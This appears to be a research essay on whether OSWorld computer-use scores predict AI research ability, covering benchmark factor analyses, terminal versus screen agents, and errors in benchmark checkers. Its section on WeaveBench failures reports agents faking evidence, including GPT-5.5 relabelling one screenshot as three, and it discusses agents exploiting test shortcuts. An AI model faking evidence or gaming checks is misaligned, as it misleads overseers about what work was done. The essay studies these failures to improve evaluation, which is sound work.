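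An August 2026 extension of the index scores each model on four abilities. The abilities that emerged were abstract puzzle-solving, scientific knowledge and reasoning, long agent tasks, and an older style of question-answering. Each benchmark has its own weights for the four, so a test can depend heavily on one ability and hardly at all on another. This version predicted scores left out of the calculation much better than a single-ability version did.

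The agent ability may be the most useful result for forecasters. The tests that define it most clearly include the Remote Labor Index, a set of freelance projects, and SWE-Bench Pro, a harder test of code repair than SWE-bench Verified. OSWorld is in the data but is not one of the tests that define the ability. The result allows a narrower indicator claim, that computer use and research engineering share an ability to complete long tasks, even if neither is closely related to answering physics questions.

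However, the data are very sparse. A table of every model against every benchmark would be only 6% full, with about six scores for the average model. When the calculation used the scores alone, repeated runs produced different sets of abilities. The runs agreed only when the calculation also assumed that human experts are at least as good as non-experts at everything and that each new model in a family is probably better than the last. The second assumption builds in some of the upward trend that makes benchmarks correlate.

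The calculation also lets a strong ability make up for a weak one, which does not fit the component claim. A version in which a test required all its abilities at once did not give a stable answer.

The ADeLe Team, which promotes its own method of rating models on 18 predefined abilities, has a more basic objection. Principal component analysis and factor analysis find only the abilities on which models differ, so they can't detect an ability that every model has or that none has. In early 2024, when every agent failed most of OSWorld, computer use could hardly have appeared as a separate ability. Psychologists can rely on a human population that changes slowly and on tests chosen over decades to cover a wide range of abilities. AI researchers have neither, and the ADeLe Team thinks this is the main reason analyses of language models have variously found one, two or three underlying factors.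 It adds that Epoch AI's analysis used mostly reasoning and maths tests, and that the scale of the index shifts as new models and benchmarks are added.

### Deep and contingent explanations

Even a perfect correlation would not explain why the scores rise together. Epoch AI describes two possibilities. In a "deep" world, a single ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, and developers can only raise that ability, which improves everything. In a "contingent" world, there are many abilities, and developers must improve each one separately. Scores still rise together because customers want models that can do everything and developers pay to improve every ability.

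AI systems have sometimes been specialized and sometimes general. AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, was better than any human at Go and could do nothing else. Early large language models learned to predict ordinary web text and then beat systems that researchers had built for particular language tasks.

The indicator claim depends heavily on which explanation is right. If the deep explanation is right, any genuine rise in OSWorld scores means that research ability has risen too. Under the contingent explanation, a rise shows that developers have spent money on computer use, and it predicts research ability only as long as they also spend on research skills. Epoch AI leans slightly towards the contingent explanation because Claude was very good at agent tasks without being exceptional at advanced mathematics, but it describes this as weak evidence.

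Training methods give some support to the idea that improvements, in Epoch AI's words, "must be paid for". *UI-Mate*, an August 2026 paper on a computer-use model, describes a tree of detailed skills for each application and a pipeline that generates more practice tasks wherever a skill has too few examples. Microsoft's Mage Team (2026), in *Mage-VL-Cowork*, did much the same with 6,915 skills and 293,806 tasks, at about 16 cents per task after the initial set-up, or roughly $46,000 in all. Developers might not bother with such detailed lists if training on any one program improved a model's use of all the others.

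A better test is to train a model on one kind of task and see what happens to its scores on another.

### Small models trained to use computers

In *SCALECUA*, Lv, Liu and colleagues (2026) did the training half of such an experiment. They used other AI systems to write nearly 3,000 practice tasks with automatic checkers. They then trained Qwen3.5-9B, a fairly small general model with 9 billion parameters, on these tasks by trial and error, giving it more practice on those it completed about half the time. Its OSWorld score rose from 41.8% to 68.7%, ahead of two much larger general models, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 (63.3%) and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 (62.9%), but behind OpenAI's GPT-5.4 (75.0%).

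Such a result would be very surprising if one general ability alone drove both kinds of score. Lv and colleagues evaluated the model only on computer-use tests, but it is hard to believe that training on a few thousand desktop tasks made a 9-billion-parameter model a better research engineer than Claude Sonnet 4.5. The practice tasks covered all ten of OSWorld's application areas, so the training closely matched the test.

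Microsoft's model is smaller still, with 4 billion parameters, and scored 66.0% on OSWorld-Verified, compared with 63.9% for the general model Qwen3.6-27B. It is a less clear example because its training included software engineering and terminal work. Its score rose from 45.56% after training on the graphical interface alone to 55.84% after further training on code, terminals and mixed tasks. Learning to code may have caused some of that rise. But the later stages also included more desktop practice and gave the model a terminal to work with, and the Mage Team's figures don't show how much each change contributed.

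Specialised training may not even carry over from one kind of screen task to another. In the same paper, Fara1.5-4B, a model built for web browsing, completed 68.0% of a set of browser tasks, compared with 58.6% for the Mage Team's model at an earlier stage of training. But Fara1.5-4B scored 13.9% on OSWorld-Verified.

*OpenComputer* (Wei, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested a range of models on 1,000 new tasks in 33 desktop applications. The table compares each model's completion rate on these tasks with its published OSWorld-Verified score.

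| Model | Type | OSWorld-Verified | OpenComputer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | General | 75.0 | 68.3 |
| Kimi K2.6 | General | 73.1 | 58.8 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | General | 56.2 | 32.3 |
| GUI-OWL-1.5-8B | Computer use | 52.3 | 5.7 |
| EvoCUA-8B | Computer use | 46.1 | 10.9 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | General | 41.8 | 7.8 |

GUI-OWL-1.5-8B scored only four points below Qwen3.5-27B on OSWorld-Verified, but Qwen3.5-27B, a larger general model, completed more than five times as many of the new tasks. Specialisation doesn't explain all of this difference, since Qwen3.5-9B is also a general model and did almost as badly as GUI-OWL. Small models seem to do poorly on the new tasks whatever their training. But GUI-OWL's ten-point lead over Qwen3.5-9B on OSWorld-Verified disappeared on the new tasks, which suggests that much of what it gained from training was specific to OSWorld.

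Size seems to matter less once a model has had intensive training for the test. *Qwen-CUA* (2026) describes a computer-use model with 397 billion parameters that scored 86.2% on OSWorld-Verified, and a version with more than a trillion parameters that scored 87.6%. The difference may be small partly because there was little room left for improvement.

How well computer-use training generalises also depends on the method. *ComputerSD* (2026) trained two models on some categories of OSWorld tasks and held back others. Ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewards the model only for the final result, improved results in the training categories and made most of the other results worse. With detailed feedback during each attempt, one of the models scored 5.9 points higher on the held-back categories than with ordinary reinforcement learning. By contrast, *UI-TARS-2 Technical Report* (2025) reports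 that reinforcement learning mostly on browser tasks carried over well to other kinds of interface.

Training that raises a model's OSWorld score can also lower its scores outside computer use. After computer-use training in *EvoCUA* (2026), a 32-billion-parameter model did worse on MMMU, a general-knowledge test that combines images with university-level questions, while a 72-billion-parameter model did about as well as before. The decline may have been avoidable, because the developers had reused general training data prepared for the larger model.

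### Does office work teach a model to code?

The best evidence for this view comes from an experiment at Surge AI, a company that sells training data. In *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering*, Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues (2026) trained a 122-billion-parameter Qwen model on 363 long office tasks. The tasks involved documents, spreadsheets, calendars and web research, but no software engineering. The model's score on SWE-Bench Pro still rose from 20.5% to 26.3%.

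That is a net gain of about 42 of the 731 coding tasks. The trained model solved 77 tasks that the original had failed, so it must have failed about 35 that the original had solved. A difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance in which tasks were chosen, though Ritchie and colleagues trained only one model, and only once.

They attribute the gain to better work habits. In one office task, the model had to calculate how often clicks on a homepage led to visits to a store. The original model divided clicks by visits, got rates above 100%, wrote that this was strange and continued. The trained model divided visits by clicks. In a coding task, the original model moved some functions and checked that the new versions were available, but left other parts of the program calling the old ones. The trained model searched for those calls and fixed them. Across all the coding tasks, the share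 of attempts in which the model ran a formal test rose from 37.5% to 73.3%, and the average number of lines it added fell from 416 to 112.

Careful checking would help with both computer use and AI research, so it could plausibly lead the two to improve together. But the office tasks did not involve a graphical interface. The model called tools by sending structured text commands to the calendar or spreadsheet service. Before the trial-and-error training, it was also trained on 3,000 successful attempts by Kimi K2.6, so some of its new habits may have come from that model. Ritchie and colleagues did not compare the results with those from an equal amount of coding practice, which might have raised the coding score much more.

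Training on code can have similarly broad effects. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026) describes training Kimi K2.7 Code on 1,700 coding tasks, 700 of them in a terminal. Its combined results on six outside benchmarks improved, including on tests released after the training data was collected. The paper concludes that the model mainly learned "a way of finishing work" and gained little new knowledge, which agrees with Surge AI's explanation.

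No published experiment appears to have trained a model on screen tasks alone and then measured its coding or research ability. Lv and colleagues have released their trained models, so anyone could run SWE-Bench Pro on the original Qwen3.5-9B and on the version that gained 27 points on OSWorld, and compare their coding scores.

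## The view that AI research runs through code and terminals

An engineer can train a language model without touching a mouse. The training program is a set of text files, and so is much of the data. A typed command sends the job to a computing cluster, and the run records its progress and errors in a log that another command can display. If the rest of AI research is like this, an agent that works well in a terminal can do all of it, even if it can't use a graphical interface. The component claim would then be false, though the indicator claim could still hold.

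### The case for typed commands

Terminals suit current agents partly because terminals are text-based and language models work best with text, according to the launch statement for Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks for agents in a terminal. Commands can also do in one step what takes many clicks. To change a setting in 200 files, a person with a mouse has to open each one, while a programmer can write a short loop.

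Lu, Lee and colleagues (2026) go further in *CUAWright* and make the terminal an agent's only means of acting. Their harness, developed at Microsoft Research and three universities, has about 3,000 lines of code. The agent normally sees only the text its commands return, and asks for a screenshot when it needs one. It keeps notes in files and writes small programs that it can reuse later in the task. Lu and colleagues conclude that digital environments are "far more programmable" than their graphical interfaces imply.

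Bechard, Marquez Ayala and colleagues at the software company ServiceNow make a similar argument about business software in *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026). Most such software has an API, a set of requests that other programs can send it. They argue that a coding agent with a terminal, a file system and access to these APIs can do many office tasks better than more elaborate agents.

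Neither paper is about AI research, but the argument seems stronger in that field because researchers write many of their own tools. *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026) describes the 89 tasks in the second version of Terminal-Bench, which include training models, configuring systems and other work familiar to AI research engineers.

Some research on agents already takes place entirely in text. *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (2026) describes an automated research system that tried to improve the code of a terminal agent. The system tested its changes on 36 Terminal-Bench tasks, and the researchers kept the other 53 for a final test. The agent's code, the changes and the scores were available without a graphical interface. The research was narrow, though, because people had chosen the problem and the measure of success.

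Terminal work is also difficult for agents. On Terminal-Bench 3.0, a harder version of the benchmark, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol completed 34.4% of the tasks and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 completed 33.8%. Newer models have since replaced both, but the results suggest that an agent can fail at a lot of technical work that doesn't require a graphical interface.

### What evaluators test

The usual tests of AI research ability fit this view. Besides SWE-bench and RE-Bench, Chan and colleagues cite MLE-bench, which uses machine-learning competitions, and PaperBench, which asks agents to reproduce published AI research. An agent can do all four, and most of the tasks behind METR's time horizons, by writing and running code.

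OSWorld's absence from the list is only weak evidence that research doesn't need computer use. Evaluators favour coding tasks partly because they are easy to score. The tests also neglect the choice of research ideas, even though research depends on it.

AI companies also have evidence that outsiders lack. Chan and colleagues recommend that companies survey their staff and run controlled comparisons of people working with and without AI. Either could reveal an obstacle that no coding test contains, such as a console that agents can't operate. Anthropic and OpenAI publish their own assessments in system cards and risk reports. Readers can't tell from the list of public tests whether either company gives any weight to computer-use scores when judging how close a model is to automating AI research.

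### The same tasks through a screen and through commands

Giving screen agents and command agents the same tasks is a better test of whether commands can replace screen work. A screen agent works through the graphical interface, while a command agent types commands or writes code. *WeaveBench* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) and *Towards Universal Digital Agents* (2026) report such comparisons on OSWorld. *GUI vs. CLI* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses 440 tasks in 18 desktop applications. Bechard and colleagues used 729 tasks on three business platforms, and Lu and colleagues used 105 of the long tasks in OSWorld 2.0. The table shows completion rates for the same model with each interface.

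| Study | Model | Screen agent (%) | Command agent (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | GPT-5.5 | 77.3 | 79.1 |
| *Towards Universal Digital Agents* | GPT-5.5 | 78.7 | 54.0 |
| Zhou and colleagues | GPT-5.4 | 59.1 | 24.3 |
| Bechard and colleagues | GPT-5.4 | 73.4 | 73.5 |
| Lu and colleagues | GPT-5.5 | 13.9 | 25.7 |

The first two rows use nearly the same tasks and the same model, but the command agents' scores differ by 25 points. Much of the difference comes from the scoring. OSWorld's checkers sometimes require the exact state that a person using the graphical interface would leave. Li and colleagues instead used a second copy of GPT-5.5 to judge whether each agent had achieved what the user wanted, and people reviewed its reasoning. On 361 tasks, the remaining gap of 1.8 points could easily be due to chance. The command agent needed about half as many steps and did better even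 in the image editor GIMP.

The other study kept OSWorld's official checkers and then audited the results, which raised the command agent's score from 54.0% to 71.8%. That is still seven points behind the screen agent, whose score was not audited. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) found that 8 of 57 recorded failures on OSWorld were successes. If the same share of the screen agent's recorded failures were successes, an audit would add about three points to its score and widen the gap.

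Zhou and colleagues got a very different result because they let their command agents use only a library of ready-made commands for each application. They wanted to separate the effect of the interface from general coding ability, so the agents could not write code to change a file directly. The library could meet only 37.6% of the conditions the checkers tested.

With the stronger GPT-5.5, the command agent completed 48.2% of the tasks. Zhou and colleagues then had GPT-5.5 repair the library, using the checkers' requirements as a guide, and the completion rate rose to 69.3%, ten points above the best screen agent. They treat this as an upper limit because the repairs were aimed at the test. Still, it shows that an AI system can write many of the missing commands itself, and an AI company could ask it to do the same for internal tools. After the repairs, the agent completed slightly fewer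 spreadsheet tasks, and its completion rate on web tasks stayed at 35.3%.

Two of the tasks show how much the command agents depend on the commands available to them. One task was to make a four-page diagram of a software system. The command agents created the pages, shapes and connecting lines directly, while the screen agents ran out of steps with most of the diagram missing. The other task was to add four chapter labels to an audio recording. The screen agents added them from the program's menus, but the command agents had no reliable command for doing so.

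A fixed list of operations also limited agents in business software. Bechard and colleagues tested a third type of agent that could only choose from such a list. When asked to order an iPad, it found no operation for placing orders and opened a support ticket instead. The terminal agent first sent its requests to the wrong addresses, but tried others until the order went through.

Across the three platforms, terminal agents did about as well as web agents with three of the four models and almost nine points better with Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. They also cost between half and one-eighth as much. But web agents did better with all four models on GitLab, by between 2 and 10 points. Software teams use GitLab to store code and discuss changes to it, so of the three platforms it is the closest to an AI researcher's work. The web agents had some advantages over an ordinary screen agent, including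 a text description of each page.

Lu and colleagues report the largest gain for commands, but their result does not show how much of it came from the interface. With GPT-5.6 Sol, their agent completed 27.6% of the tasks when it could keep its own files and 15.5% when it could not. The official screen-based harness completed 27.3% with the same model, so the advantage that commands had with GPT-5.5 almost disappeared. Commands still cost less, at $4.40 per task compared with $13.90, partly because of a price cut.

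Other comparisons also show that commands save time more reliably than they raise completion rates. Wei and colleagues compared screen and command agents on 343 desktop tasks that suited both interfaces. The screen agents passed more often, but Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, took 141 seconds on average, while the GPT-5.4 screen agent took 288. *Beyond the GUI Paradigm* (2026) reports that every command agent beat every screen agent on 45 phone tasks, but the tasks had been chosen to favour commands.

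Agents can also combine the two. In *OSWorld-MCP*, Jia, Liao and colleagues (2025) gave screen agents 158 ready-made tools for OSWorld's applications. The success rate of OpenAI's o3 rose from 8.3% to 20.4%, while Claude 4 Sonnet's rose only from 40.1% to 43.3%. Some of the tools came from code that o3 had written to solve OSWorld tasks, although reviewers removed those that were useful for only one task.

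Agents can use terminal commands for much more than programming, but some ordinary office work isn't easy to do that way. *TUA-Bench* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested terminal agents on 120 tasks that included editing documents, managing email and using scientific software. The best agent, Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8, scored 65.8%.

### What commands cannot reach

Defenders of the component claim can reply that these comparisons mostly use tasks that both kinds of agent can do. *CUA-Universe* (2026) argues that terminal agents "cannot handle operations that depend on visual state" and trains agents to switch between the two interfaces.

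Li and colleagues built WeaveBench to test that kind of switching. Its 114 tasks include finding a fault on a monitoring dashboard and then correcting a configuration file. Agents that could use only commands passed at most 3.5% of the tasks, and agents that could use only a screen passed at most 1.8%. The best agent in the same comparison passed 35.1% when it could use both.

These figures overstate how often the work itself needs a screen, because the tasks require screenshots as evidence. An agent that fixed the fault but supplied no screenshot of the dashboard could still fail. But the benchmark's own classification lists at least 50 tasks that also involve another operation possible only in a graphical interface. Examples include spotting a fault that appears only when the computer draws the image, and comparing several panels of a debugger, a program for examining faulty code.

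Lu and colleagues' terminal agent passed 53.5% of the same 114 tasks, compared with 35.1% for GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's own coding harness with graphical tools added. The terminal agent could do these tasks because typed commands can capture the screen, load the image into the model, and move the mouse. GPT-5.5 often worked this way in Li and colleagues' tests too, even though it had separate tools for the screen. Those tools accounted for 33.9% of its actions, but the graphical share rose to 62.9% when Li and colleagues also counted screenshots and clicks made through typed commands.

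That weakens the case against the component claim. An agent that sends a click through a terminal still has to know where to click. Lu and colleagues' results are good evidence that a terminal is an efficient way to control a computer, but not that an agent can do without the skills OSWorld was designed to test.

An agent can look at a picture without operating a graphical program. In another of Lu and colleagues' experiments, GPT-5.5 had to write code for a three-dimensional object from four drawings of it. The agent could run the code, look at an image of the result and correct its mistakes without opening a design program. The average overlap with the correct shape was 79.0%. The published figure for the same model with the benchmark's own tools is 55.8%, though on a different selection of objects. A research agent could judge a plot in the same way, by saving it as an image file. Research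 with results that must be seen therefore needs vision, but not necessarily menus and buttons.

Information in applications built for people is harder to dismiss. A team may record the reason for an experiment in a chat thread, or rely on a supplier's dashboard that has no API. Even when there is an API, an administrator may refuse to let an agent use it. Bechard and colleagues keep a browser as a fallback for tasks that can't be done any other way. This is sensible, but by doing so they concede that some such tasks exist.

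### Diagnosing a failed training run

Suppose a model's error suddenly rises during overnight training, and the run stops an hour later. An agent has to find the cause and restart the run. The table shows an invented but fairly ordinary version of this job.

| Step | How to do it by command | Does it need a screen? |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm that the run has stopped | Ask the program that schedules jobs on the cluster | No |
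| Find the first fault | Search each machine's log | No |
| Examine the rise in error | Read the recorded values, or plot them to an image file | Only if the dashboard won't export them |
| Inspect the data used just before the rise | Print the text and open pictures as files | No, but pictures require vision |
| Find out whether a colleague changed a setting | Read the code's history and search the team's chat through its API | Only if the agent has no access to the chat's API |
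| Test the suspected cause | Run a short copy from the last saved version of the model | No |
| Replace a faulty machine | Send a request to the cloud provider's API | Only if the provider or the company insists on the web console |
| Restart the run and watch it | Submit the job and follow the log | No |

Five of the eight steps need no graphical interface. Whether the other three need one depends on what suppliers offer and what the company permits, and a large AI company can probably arrange command access to all three. A small research group that rents its machines and uses other companies' dashboards may have less choice. Counting steps also understates the problem, because one blocked step can hold up the whole run.

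The hardest step is probably deciding which of several possible causes is the real one. In one WeaveBench failure, for example, Claude Opus 4.7 had to work out why a program kept running out of memory and crashing. It saw that the memory limit equaled the amount the program had requested, assumed this was the cause, and doubled the limit. The program crashed again within 90 seconds because a Java process inside it was ignoring the limit. The agent could have found this out with a typed command but never checked, so better clicking would not have helped.

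### Evidence that would count against the view

If AI research runs through code and terminals, research agents should usually fail because they choose poor experiments or misread results, and rarely because they reach a graphical interface they can't use. If agents with good command-line access repeatedly had to wait for a person to click something, that would be evidence against this view.

WeaveBench provides the closest evidence so far, although its tasks aren't AI research. Li and colleagues classified 1,735 failures by three leading models. Less than 4% came from misreading the screen, while 35.2% involved faked evidence or other forbidden shortcuts, and another 30.4% involved stopping early or losing track of the work. *OSWorld2.0* similarly reports that agents on long computer tasks tended to forget constraints and skip checks, and that basic control of the screen was not the main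 problem.

However, some of those failures began in a graphical interface. Claude Opus 4.7 tried 14 times to open a panel in CloudCompare, a program for three-dimensional scans, then stopped without delivering anything. In another task, GPT-5.5 had to build a monitoring dashboard and take screenshots of three of its panels. It took a screenshot of the first, then cropped and relabelled it to stand in for the other two. Li and colleagues count this as cheating, but an agent may cheat because it finds the interface hard to use. The 4% figure therefore probably underestimates how often graphical interfaces cause trouble.

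Li and colleagues also say that three-dimensional modelling and design, the two most graphical kinds of work, had the lowest pass rates for every reasonably capable model, but their own figures contradict this. In the main comparison, GPT-5.5 passed 40.0% of the design tasks, its best result in any category, and only 23.1% of the data analysis tasks. There were just 10 design tasks, so the difference may be due to chance, but it doesn't support the idea that screens were the main obstacle.

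None of these comparisons used AI research tasks. A direct test would give the same research projects to agents with and without access to a graphical interface, and record each time a person had to step in. It would also count clicks sent through a terminal as screen work, since otherwise the command agents would appear to need the screen less than they do.

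## Are the pass and fail verdicts correct?

A benchmark score depends on the checker as well as the agent. The audit that raised a command agent's OSWorld score from 54.0% to 71.8% did so without changing the agent. A checker can make a score too low by failing an agent that completed the task (a missed success), or too high by passing one that didn't (a false success).

### How benchmarks decide

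Most desktop benchmarks grade results with scripts like OSWorld's, which inspect files and application settings and can reject valid results that the designers didn't foresee. One OSWorld task was to join two tables stored as text files, but the instruction didn't specify what to do with the second table's header row. XLANG Lab concluded that it had to accept every reasonable way of joining the tables. It also found that its checkers had rejected spreadsheet formulas that gave the same result as the reference but were written differently.

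If a task ends with an answer or a web page, the checker may compare only text or web addresses. WebArena, a set of tasks on copies of shopping sites, forums and other websites, includes a question about the national park closest to the largest city in Maine. *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that answered in a full sentence naming Acadia National Park. The checker accepted only the park's name, so it failed the answer. Matching web addresses is equally unreliable, because a site can change their format at any time.

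A rubric divides the task into checkpoints worth points, and the score is the share of the available points that the agent earns. OSWorld 2.0 uses checkpoints for its longer tasks. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) found that rubrics written by language models often contained requirements the task never mentioned, so an agent could do everything the user asked and still lose points. Checkpoints can also overlap. If a rubric checks the product, size, price and delivery date separately, an agent that picks the wrong product may lose points four times for one mistake.

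The most flexible method is to have a model judge the run from the instruction, the agent's actions and some screenshots. These judges tend to overlook unfinished work. In an example from Lù and colleagues, a user asked an agent to buy the cheapest cereal with a character on the box. The agent put the right cereal in the basket and stopped, but the judge, a version of GPT-4o, wrote that the agent had bought it.

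### An audit of 150 recorded failures

The July 2026 audit by Dong and colleagues is the most detailed check of failure verdicts. It covered 150 public runs that five benchmarks had scored as failures. GPT-5.5 and a Claude Sonnet model independently examined every run, including the screenshots, and labelled each one a genuine failure, a missed success, a broken task or unclear. Two groups of people then independently reviewed 104 of the runs, including all 74 on which the models had disagreed about the verdict or the cause of the failure. For the other 46, the audit used the answer the two models had agreed on.

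Of the 150 failure verdicts, 23 were wrong. That is 15.3%, with a 95% confidence interval of 10.4% to 22.0%.

| Benchmark | What the checker inspects | Runs | Missed successes | Broken tasks | Wrong verdicts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | Final state of the machine | 57 | 8 | 2 | 17.5 |
| WebArena | Answers, web addresses and page content | 23 | 5 | 0 | 21.7 |
| VisualWebArena | The same, for tasks that involve images | 23 | 3 | 0 | 13.0 |
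| AssistantBench | Answers to questions about the live web | 23 | 0 | 5 | 21.7 |
| WorkArena | Records in business software | 24 | 0 | 0 | 0.0 |
| All | | 150 | 16 | 7 | 15.3 |

A broken task is one that the agent had no fair chance of completing. One OSWorld task was to report the battery percentage of a virtual machine that had no battery. On AssistantBench, an agent looking for a restaurant got an error page on one search engine and a CAPTCHA on another.

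Finding no errors in 24 WorkArena runs is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 14%. For OSWorld, the same calculation gives a range of roughly 10% to 29%. Checking is easier in WorkArena, because its checkers read specific fields in a database.

The reviewers' own judgements also varied. On the 104 runs that everyone reviewed, Claude considered 7.7% of the verdicts wrong, GPT-5.5 and one human group 13.5%, and the other human group 20.2%. The two human groups gave the same label to 85.6% of the runs, but much of that agreement was to be expected because most of the runs really were failures. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, allows for this. With *pₒ* as the observed agreement and *pₑ* as the agreement expected by chance, the formula is:

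κ = (*pₒ* − *pₑ*) / (1 − *pₑ*)

κ is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The published κ for the two groups is 0.59, which implies that they would have agreed on about 65% of the runs by chance. That is only moderate agreement, though the audit had deliberately chosen many of the hardest cases for human review. Screenshots also made a large difference. Without them, GPT-5.5 found 8 missed successes instead of 14.

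### Why the genuine failures happened

Dong and colleagues then looked for the earliest decisive mistake in each of the 122 genuine failures:

| Where the run went wrong | Typical mistakes | Share (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Ignoring part of the instruction, repeating a plan that doesn't work, relying on a feature that doesn't exist | 35.2 |
| Execution | Clicking the wrong place, misusing a tool, losing information from an earlier step | 13.9 |
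| Checking and feedback | Stopping too soon, not checking the result, repeating an action that has no effect | 39.3 |
| Another cause, or unclear | | 11.5 |

The most common single mistake, at 29.5%, was repeating an action without noticing that nothing had changed. In one WorkArena run, the agent clicked a button marked "ALL RESULTS" 27 times while the page still showed no results.

Clicking in the wrong place was the decisive mistake in only 9 of the 122 failures. In 2024, inaccurate clicks appeared in more than three quarters of the failures that OSWorld's designers sampled, although the two studies classified failures differently. If most failures now come from poor planning and checking, that gives the indicator claim some support, because research also depends on planning and checking.

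The support is limited, however, because the two models agreed only moderately on the causes of failure (κ = 0.41) and many of the runs are old. The 93 web runs came from the collection that Lù and colleagues published in April 2025, in which the agents used GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and two open models of similar age. Current agents may fail for different reasons.

The audit also looked only at recorded failures, so it can't show how many recorded successes were false.

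### Faulty tasks in OSWorld

Epoch AI checked OSWorld's tasks instead of its runs. One reviewer classified every task, and a second independently assessed a random sample. They concluded that about 10% of the tasks have serious errors.

Some checkers are too strict. One task is to find hire cars available at Boston's airport from the 10th to the 11th of the next month. The checker requires pick-up and return at noon, which the instruction doesn't mention. Other checkers are too lax. In another task, a user complains that the cells of a spreadsheet are too big and asks the agent to zoom out a little. The spreadsheet opens at 260%, and the checker accepts any lower figure. Epoch AI's reviewers found that a click on the zoom bar could shrink the sheet to 10%, which would be useless to the user but still pass. Some reference answers are also wrong. One task asks for the "medium price" in a table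 and gives 24.93 as the answer, but the reviewers calculated 25.27.

These errors remained after XLANG Lab had spent more than 400 hours on four rounds of checks before the first release, and about ten people had later spent roughly two months dealing with some 300 reported problems. The lab changed the checkers where possible and left the instructions alone, so that new scores would stay closer to old ones.

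Epoch AI's 10% is a share of tasks and the audit's 17.5% is a share of failures, so they are easier to reconcile than they look. If an agent fails half the tasks and 17.5% of those verdicts are wrong, about 9% of all tasks are wrongly marked as failed. The two figures still measure different things, because Epoch AI's also counts lax checkers, which can't produce a wrongly recorded failure.

Epoch AI considers a 10% error rate normal for an AI benchmark, and other evidence suggests that many are worse. In *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) used an AI agent to inspect 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. The agent reported major problems in 25.7% of all tasks, 20.6% of agent tasks and 14.1% of coding tasks. The agent also makes mistakes. On Terminal-Bench 2, it found 14 of the 21 problems that the benchmark's maintainers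 had fixed. Only 58.3% of its findings closely matched problems on the maintainers' list, though some of the rest may have been real problems that the maintainers had missed.

Removing the tasks with reported problems raised average performance on SWE-bench Verified by 9.9% and on Terminal-Bench 2 by 9.6%. Coding tests are closer to AI research than OSWorld is, but their verdicts aren't necessarily more reliable. Forecasters who compare the two kinds of score are comparing numbers that both contain errors of this sort.

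### Why errors matter more near the ceiling

Let *S* be the recorded score, *m* the share of recorded failures that were really successes, and *f* the share of recorded successes that were really failures. Then:

corrected score = *S* + *m*(1 − *S*) − *fS*

Suppose an agent scores 80% on OSWorld and, as in the audit, 14% of its recorded failures were really successes. Correcting those adds 2.8 percentage points (14% of 20%), which raises the score to 82.8%. Some recorded successes may also be false, but nobody knows how many. The agent has four recorded successes for every recorded failure, so if only 3.5% of the successes were false, the score would return to 80%. If 5% were false, it would fall to 78.8%.

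If *m* stayed at 14%, the correction would shrink as scores rose, to 0.7 points at a score of 95%. But *m* probably rises as agents improve, because they complete more of the tasks on which the checker rejects correct work. In an invented benchmark of 100 tasks, the checkers reject correct work on 8 tasks and make no other errors. An agent completes the same share of those 8 tasks as of the other 92.

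| Tasks really completed (%) | Recorded score (%) | Share of recorded failures that are wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 46.0 | 7 |
| 80 | 73.6 | 24 |
| 95 | 87.4 | 60 |
| 100 | 92.0 | 100 |

The faulty checkers hardly matter for the weakest agent. But if an agent really completes 95% of the tasks, they cause most of its recorded failures, so studying those failures would reveal little about what the agent can't do. A perfect agent would score 92%. To score higher, it would have to guess requirements that the instructions don't state, such as the noon pick-up for the hire car. Training on very similar tasks might teach an agent to guess them, but would hardly make it better at using a computer.

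Small differences between the leading models are also hard to interpret. The two Qwen-CUA models scored 86.2% and 87.6% on OSWorld-Verified, a gap of about five tasks out of 361. A few wrong verdicts could reverse their order, even before accounting for variation between repeated runs.

### False successes

Some of the best evidence on recorded successes comes from Lù and colleagues, who had six experts on web agents label 1,302 runs on five benchmarks as successes or failures. The experts judged 83.8% of the runs that the official checkers passed to be successes, so about one pass in six was false. But the checkers passed only 55.9% of the runs that the experts judged successful. Missed successes therefore far outnumbered false passes, and most of the official scores were too low. On WebArena, for example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 30.8% officially and 55.1% according to the experts.

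The errors affected some models more than others. WebArena's checkers gave Qwen2.5-VL a score of 29.5% and GPT-4o 25.6%, while the experts gave Qwen2.5-VL 33.3% and GPT-4o 42.3%. A benchmark can therefore rank models in the wrong order even when its errors lower every model's score.

These rates shouldn't be applied directly to OSWorld, which uses different checkers. If one in six of its recorded successes were false, a score of 80% would fall by about 13 points. There appears to be no published human audit of OSWorld's recorded successes. The nearest substitute is *VeriCUA* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026), which used an AI verifier to check 814 recorded runs from OSWorld, WebArena and a phone benchmark. The verifier disagreed with the official verdict on 81 runs, and a model from a different family, which was shown neither verdict, agreed with the verifier on 51 of them. *VeriCUA* doesn't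 separate false successes from missed successes.

They also ran a new agent on 361 OSWorld tasks and found that about 18 of its roughly 200 recorded failures were really successes. This 9% rate is lower than the 14% in the human-reviewed audit, but it includes only the errors that their verifier detected.

An agent can also gain credit without doing the task, by exploiting a weakness in the test. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) found some kind of shortcut to the score in 24 of one agent benchmark's 36 tasks, though this doesn't prove that any agent used one. OSWorld's expected results are public, so an agent with internet access could in principle look them up, but Epoch AI knew of no agent that had.

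### How accurate are model judges?

Scripts take a lot of work to write, and many tasks have no single result that a script could check. Researchers therefore increasingly use model judges, both to score agents and to choose which runs to train them on.

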